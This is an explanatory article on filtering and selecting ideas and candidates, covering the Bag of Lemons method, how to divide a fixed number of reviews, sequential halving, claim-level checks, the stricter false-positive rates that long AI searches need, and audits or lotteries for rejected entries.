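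All these tests measure agreement with experts, so a good idea that the experts missed counts as a bad one. The screen and the experts may both favour detailed, clearly written entries. Word count predicted the shortlist almost as well as the other measures, but entrants can easily pad their text. With a language model, anyone can now submit a long entry full of the expected vocabulary. A screen fitted to older contests may therefore become less accurate, much as tailored applications stopped predicting ability on Freelancer.

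*Smarter Idea Selection* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, advises managers to decide in advance how many good ideas they are willing to lose. It recommends screening out fewer ideas in new fields, where a rejected idea might have been a breakthrough, and recording the hours saved and the good ideas missed.

### Why it helps to ask for the worst ideas

People can also do the initial filtering. In *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, Klein and Garcia (2015) asked about 60 current and former members of a university laboratory to judge 48 ideas for making the lab more productive. An expert committee had already identified 19 of the ideas as good. Klein and Garcia split the raters into three similar groups and paid them for accuracy. One group rated every idea from 1 to 5, another distributed ten stars among the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent,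 and the third distributed ten "lemons" among those they thought least likely to be.

The table gives each method's accuracy as the area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lemons for the worst ideas | 0.89 | 24 minutes |
| Rating every idea | 0.74 | 75 minutes |
| Ten stars for the best ideas | 0.62 | 25 minutes |

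Klein and Garcia explain that an excellent idea has to be useful, affordable and practical, while one serious flaw is enough to reject an idea. A rater who knows nothing about costs can still spot an idea that nobody would use. A varied group of raters can therefore remove many bad ideas even if no single rater could judge a whole idea well.

In this pool, 40% of the ideas were good, which makes filtering much easier than in a contest where one idea in 1,000 is worth having. Lemons also don't identify the best of the surviving ideas. With 1,000 ideas, each rater would have to read far more to find the ten worst. *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons* (Lukumon and Klein, 2023) reports experiments with 850 people in which accuracy depended on how many tokens each rater got, so a seeker cannot assume that ten is right for every pool.

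*When Crowds Give You Lemons* describes a version that shows voters a wider range of ideas, so that some kinds do not get all the attention. In a real-world test, it cut the pool in half and kept 94% of the top ideas. That result looks better than the word-based screen's, but this method requires people to read the ideas, and the two tests used different pools and different definitions of a good idea.

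### How to divide 100 reviews

After screening, the seeker still has to decide how many reviews each candidate should get. Suppose 100 candidates remain, the seeker has capacity for 100 reviews, and one review has a ρ of 0.5. A seeker who wants the best winner should divide the reviews among a minority of the candidates and ignore the rest, even though reviewing every candidate once may seem fairest.

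A ρ of 0.5 means that the variance of a review's errors is three times the variance of quality, because 1/0.5² − 1 = 3. Averaging k reviews with unrelated errors divides the error variance by k, which gives:

ρ of the average = 1/√(1 + 3/k)

With four reviews per candidate, that factor is 1/√1.75, or 0.76. The seeker can then review only 25 candidates, chosen at random, and the best of 25 is expected to be 1.97 standard deviations above average. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected quality of the chosen candidate, 1.49 standard deviations above average. The last column assumes that half of the error variance is common to all reviews of the same candidate.

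| Candidates reviewed | Reviews each | ρ of the average | Expected best of the pool | Expected quality of the choice | Same, with half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.63 | 2.25 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.97 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 1.35 | 0.95 |

When the errors in different reviews are unrelated, the best plan is to leave 75 candidates unread. Ten reviews per candidate is too many, because the added accuracy no longer makes up for considering fewer candidates.

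If reviews of the same candidate share half their error, the formula becomes 1/√(1 + 1.5 + 1.5/k). Reviewing each candidate twice is then no better than reviewing it once, and reviewing it four times is worse. A seeker who runs the same AI judge repeatedly is probably in this situation, and should instead review more candidates or use a different kind of judge for the second review.

The best way to divide 100 reviews among candidates also depends on ρ, the correlation between a single review and a candidate's true quality. If ρ is 0.8, reviewing all 100 candidates once and picking the top-rated one gives an expected quality 2.01 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.84 for reviewing 25 candidates four times each. If ρ is 0.3, reviewing all 100 once gives 0.75, while reviewing ten candidates ten times each gives 1.09. A seeker who does not know ρ can first estimate it by having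 a few candidates reviewed twice.

### Staged elimination

The seeker can do better than any row of the table by using early scores to decide which candidates to review again. For example, it could review 50 candidates once, then give the ten with the highest scores five more reviews each, which still uses 100 reviews in total. If the seeker chooses the finalist with the best average over all six reviews, the expected quality is about 1.75, compared with 1.49 for the best equal division.

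The first round only has to get the best candidate into the top ten, and most reviews then go to candidates with a real chance of winning. Some good candidates are still eliminated in the first round, and the seeker never learns that they were good.

*Sequential halving* does this in regular steps. The seeker spends about the same number of reviews in every round and drops the lower-scoring half each time, so each survivor gets twice as many reviews in the next round. For example, 32 candidates get one review each, the best 16 get two more, and the best eight get four more. After these 96 reviews, the seeker picks the candidate with the highest average among the last eight. With a ρ of 0.5 for a single review and unrelated errors, the expected quality is about 1.7.

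Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. If half of the error is common to all reviews of a candidate, the 50-then-10 plan gives about 1.34, only a little more than the 1.25 from one review each. A later round is more useful if it uses a different check, such as a prototype after a written review, because a prototype can reveal a mistake that all the first readers made.

Sequential halving belongs to a family of methods called multi-armed bandits, which use the results so far to decide what to test next. Bell and colleagues point out that these methods suit questions that ordinary people can answer quickly, such as whether they like a design. They are harder to use when the only competent reviewers are a few busy experts or when the ideas are confidential.

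AI pipelines often have a score that takes few resources to compute for every candidate and a resource-intensive check that settles whether a candidate is correct. The operator has to decide when to check the highest-scoring candidate and when to generate more. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) gives a rule for adjusting how much to generate and check on each problem. It proves that the rule comes within a fixed factor of the best possible performance by someone who already knew the distribution of scores and successes.

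The proof assumes that a higher-scoring candidate is always at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one, and the paper shows that some such assumption is necessary. A judge that gives its highest scores to polished but incorrect candidates would violate the assumption. The experiments also covered only problems that the model could solve, so they don't measure the effort wasted when no candidate is correct.

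### Testing what many candidates share

Sometimes one check can provide evidence about many candidates. Suppose an engineer has 64 proposed repairs for a program, and they differ on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain input can ever be empty. If the repairs cover every combination of answers, the engineer can find the right one by answering the six questions. If the engineer instead tested complete repairs one by one, they would need 60 tests to have more than a 95% chance of identifying the right one.

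*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for the general case. When K candidates cover all combinations of a set of yes-or-no claims, checking the claims takes log₂ K tests, while testing whole candidates takes a number of tests proportional to K. The paper's selection method records which candidates contain each claim and which contradict it. When checks are limited, it runs the ones most likely to change the choice.

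The saving in practice was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidate answers to each question. An AI model could check details such as the body part shown instead of judging whole answers. The method chose the right answer 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more often than a majority vote, and for two sets the gain could have been due to chance.

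The AI model's checks of single claims were too weak, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its judgements of complete answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72 but used twice as much of the budget. A shared test saves effort only if somebody can answer the smaller question more reliably or with less work than the whole one, as a programmer often can.

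Better selection also could not help when no candidate was correct. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them none of the 16 answers was right.

A method that looks for disagreements among candidates skips any claim they all share, because checking it would not change their ranking. That makes sense when the seeker must choose one of them. But candidates from one model can all contain the same mistake, and then the seeker should reject them all. For example, before comparing hundreds of AI-written proofs, a mathematician should check the definition they all rely on. Several of Aletheia's valid proofs were useless because they used the wrong meaning of a technical term.

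### Stricter checks for rarer discoveries

An evaluation budget that is adequate at the start of a long search may be too small later. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them. The easiest discoveries tend to come first. After that, most correct candidates repeat something already known, so new correct ones become rarer while wrong ones keep arriving.

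The false positive rate therefore has to fall as the search goes on. Suppose 90% of candidates are wrong, the check accepts 90% of correct ones, and the seeker wants at most a tenth of the accepted new results to be wrong. If 1% of candidates are correct and new, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.11%. When only 0.1% are correct and new, the limit falls to about 0.011%.

Extra checks can reach such rates, but they take time and reject some correct candidates. Three unrelated checks that each accept 5% of wrong candidates together accept only 0.0125% of them. That is strict enough at first, but later the seeker would need a fourth check. If each check accepts 90% of correct candidates, only 73% of them pass three checks and 66% pass four. Checks that miss the same errors would let many more wrong candidates through.

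Avestimehr and colleagues also include the effort of checking in their model. When checking a candidate takes much more effort than generating it, the number of checks available limits how many candidates the system can use in each round. Generating more then achieves nothing, and reducing false positives near the end of the search takes still more checking. Even with the checking left out, repeated discoveries slow progress. In one case the model covers, finding twice as many distinct results takes about four times as many candidates.

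If this kind of system accepts a wrong result and trains on it, it may also drift toward producing similar wrong results. Avestimehr and colleagues show that keeping the system close to its original model at each round of training limits this drift and preserves some chance of finding things it has not yet tried. This does not remove wrong results the system has already accepted.

These are mathematical results about a simplified system, not measurements of real laboratories. In practice, they imply that a seeker should reserve more checking per candidate for the later stages, when early successes may tempt them to check less.

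### Ideas that arrive after the screen

The order of the steps can matter as much as the amount of checking. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams 40 minutes to design a product. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 reviewing their work. The researchers randomly assigned some teams to have an AI model only during the search and others to have the same model only during selection.

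Teams with early access and teams with late access used the model about equally often, with roughly 14 requests per team. But four expert raters scored the early-access teams' work 0.62 standard deviations higher for creativity. Late access brought no detectable improvement over having no AI, and access throughout was no better than early access.

Teams with early access to the model had about 20 distinct ideas when the search ended and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Teams without AI had about four ideas at that point, as did teams with late access. The late-access teams then went back to searching, and 29% of their requests during selection asked for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had the model throughout. The late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than the teams without AI, but the proposals were no more creative.

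Huang and colleagues argue that teams add late ideas without comparing them with others, because when little time is left they would rather develop their proposals than stop to judge a new idea. Logs from the experiment support this. Teams were more likely to copy late AI text into a submission almost word for word without it ever appearing in their chat.

Teams may have kept extra ideas because they were told that quantity would also count. A credit of just 0.1 points per proposal would have put the late-access teams ahead of those without AI. A seeker who wants one excellent entry should therefore avoid rewarding the number of proposals. Scores from a panel of ten AI judges reflected the benefit of having AI but not the harm from having it late, so a company that relied on AI judges might not discover that harm.

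The experiment tested small teams under heavy time pressure, and a longer project would leave more time to compare late ideas. Even so, it takes little effort to require any idea that arrives after the screen to beat one of the surviving ideas before it joins them. The same rule makes sense in an AI pipeline that revises its best candidates, since a revision made after the last test is in effect a new, untested candidate.

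### Second chances for rejected candidates

Any method of discarding candidates could repeatedly discard the same kind. A word-based screen removes ideas described in unfamiliar terms, and expert panels tend to mark down very novel proposals. If the seeker trains a screen on a panel's past decisions, the screen will apply the panel's preferences to many more candidates.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest training screening models on how products did after launch instead of on what panels chose. They also recommend putting all ideas into a common format, hiding the submitters' names, and having an AI model write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores them. These proposals follow from research on how people judge, which is weaker support than a test showing that they rescue good ideas. Having an AI model argue for each idea could backfire, since the screeners at MIT Solve tended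 to follow persuasive explanations whether or not the explanations improved the decision.

To estimate how many good candidates a screen is rejecting, the seeker can audit it by evaluating a random sample of the rejected candidates as carefully as the accepted ones. Google DeepMind's mathematicians, for example, graded 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier had marked as potentially correct, but none of the 488 it had not. If they had also read a random 50 of those 488, about a quarter more answers in total, and found none correct, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the 488 were correct.

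An audit of that size is unlikely to find something rare. If two of the 488 had been important discoveries, a random 50 would have included at least one only about 19% of the time. A seeker who mainly wants to recover lost ideas should look where the screen is most likely to be wrong, such as just below the cut-off or among entries that a second, different judge liked. But a targeted sample will contain a higher share of good candidates than the rest of the rejects, so the seeker cannot use it to estimate how many the screen missed overall.

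The seeker can also reserve places in the final for unusual entries. Suppose 20 of 100 entries are unusual and as good as the others on average, but every judge marks them down by one standard deviation. If ρ is 0.5 within each group, the highest-scoring unusual entry has an expected quality of 0.93, compared with about 1.0 for the second-highest-scoring ordinary entry, so giving it that entry's place lowers expected quality only slightly. Choosing the unusual entry by lottery would be much worse, with an expected quality of zero, because it would ignore the judges' scores, which can still be used to rank unusual entries against one another when all are marked down equally.

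A lottery makes more sense near the cut-off, where the judges can hardly tell the candidates apart. When a seeker ranks 100 candidates with a ρ of 0.5, the one in 15th place is really better than the one in tenth place about 46% of the time. Drawing lots among candidates near the cut-off for the last few places in a final of ten would therefore lower the quality of the final very little. Drawing from all 90 rejected candidates would lower it more, because the expected quality of a random rejected candidate is about 0.1 standard deviations below average, while that of the candidate in tenth place is about 0.65 above.

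That case for lotteries rests on arithmetic and does not show that a lottery would find better winners. The clearest benefit of a lottery is that a company could learn how many good ideas it turns down, by developing a few rejected ideas at random and following them as closely as its favourites. It could not learn this from sales figures like Quirky's.

A lottery also rewards people for submitting more entries. If an entry takes almost no effort to produce, an open draw would attract even more of them, so the seeker should limit the draw to one entry per person and to entries that have already passed a basic check.
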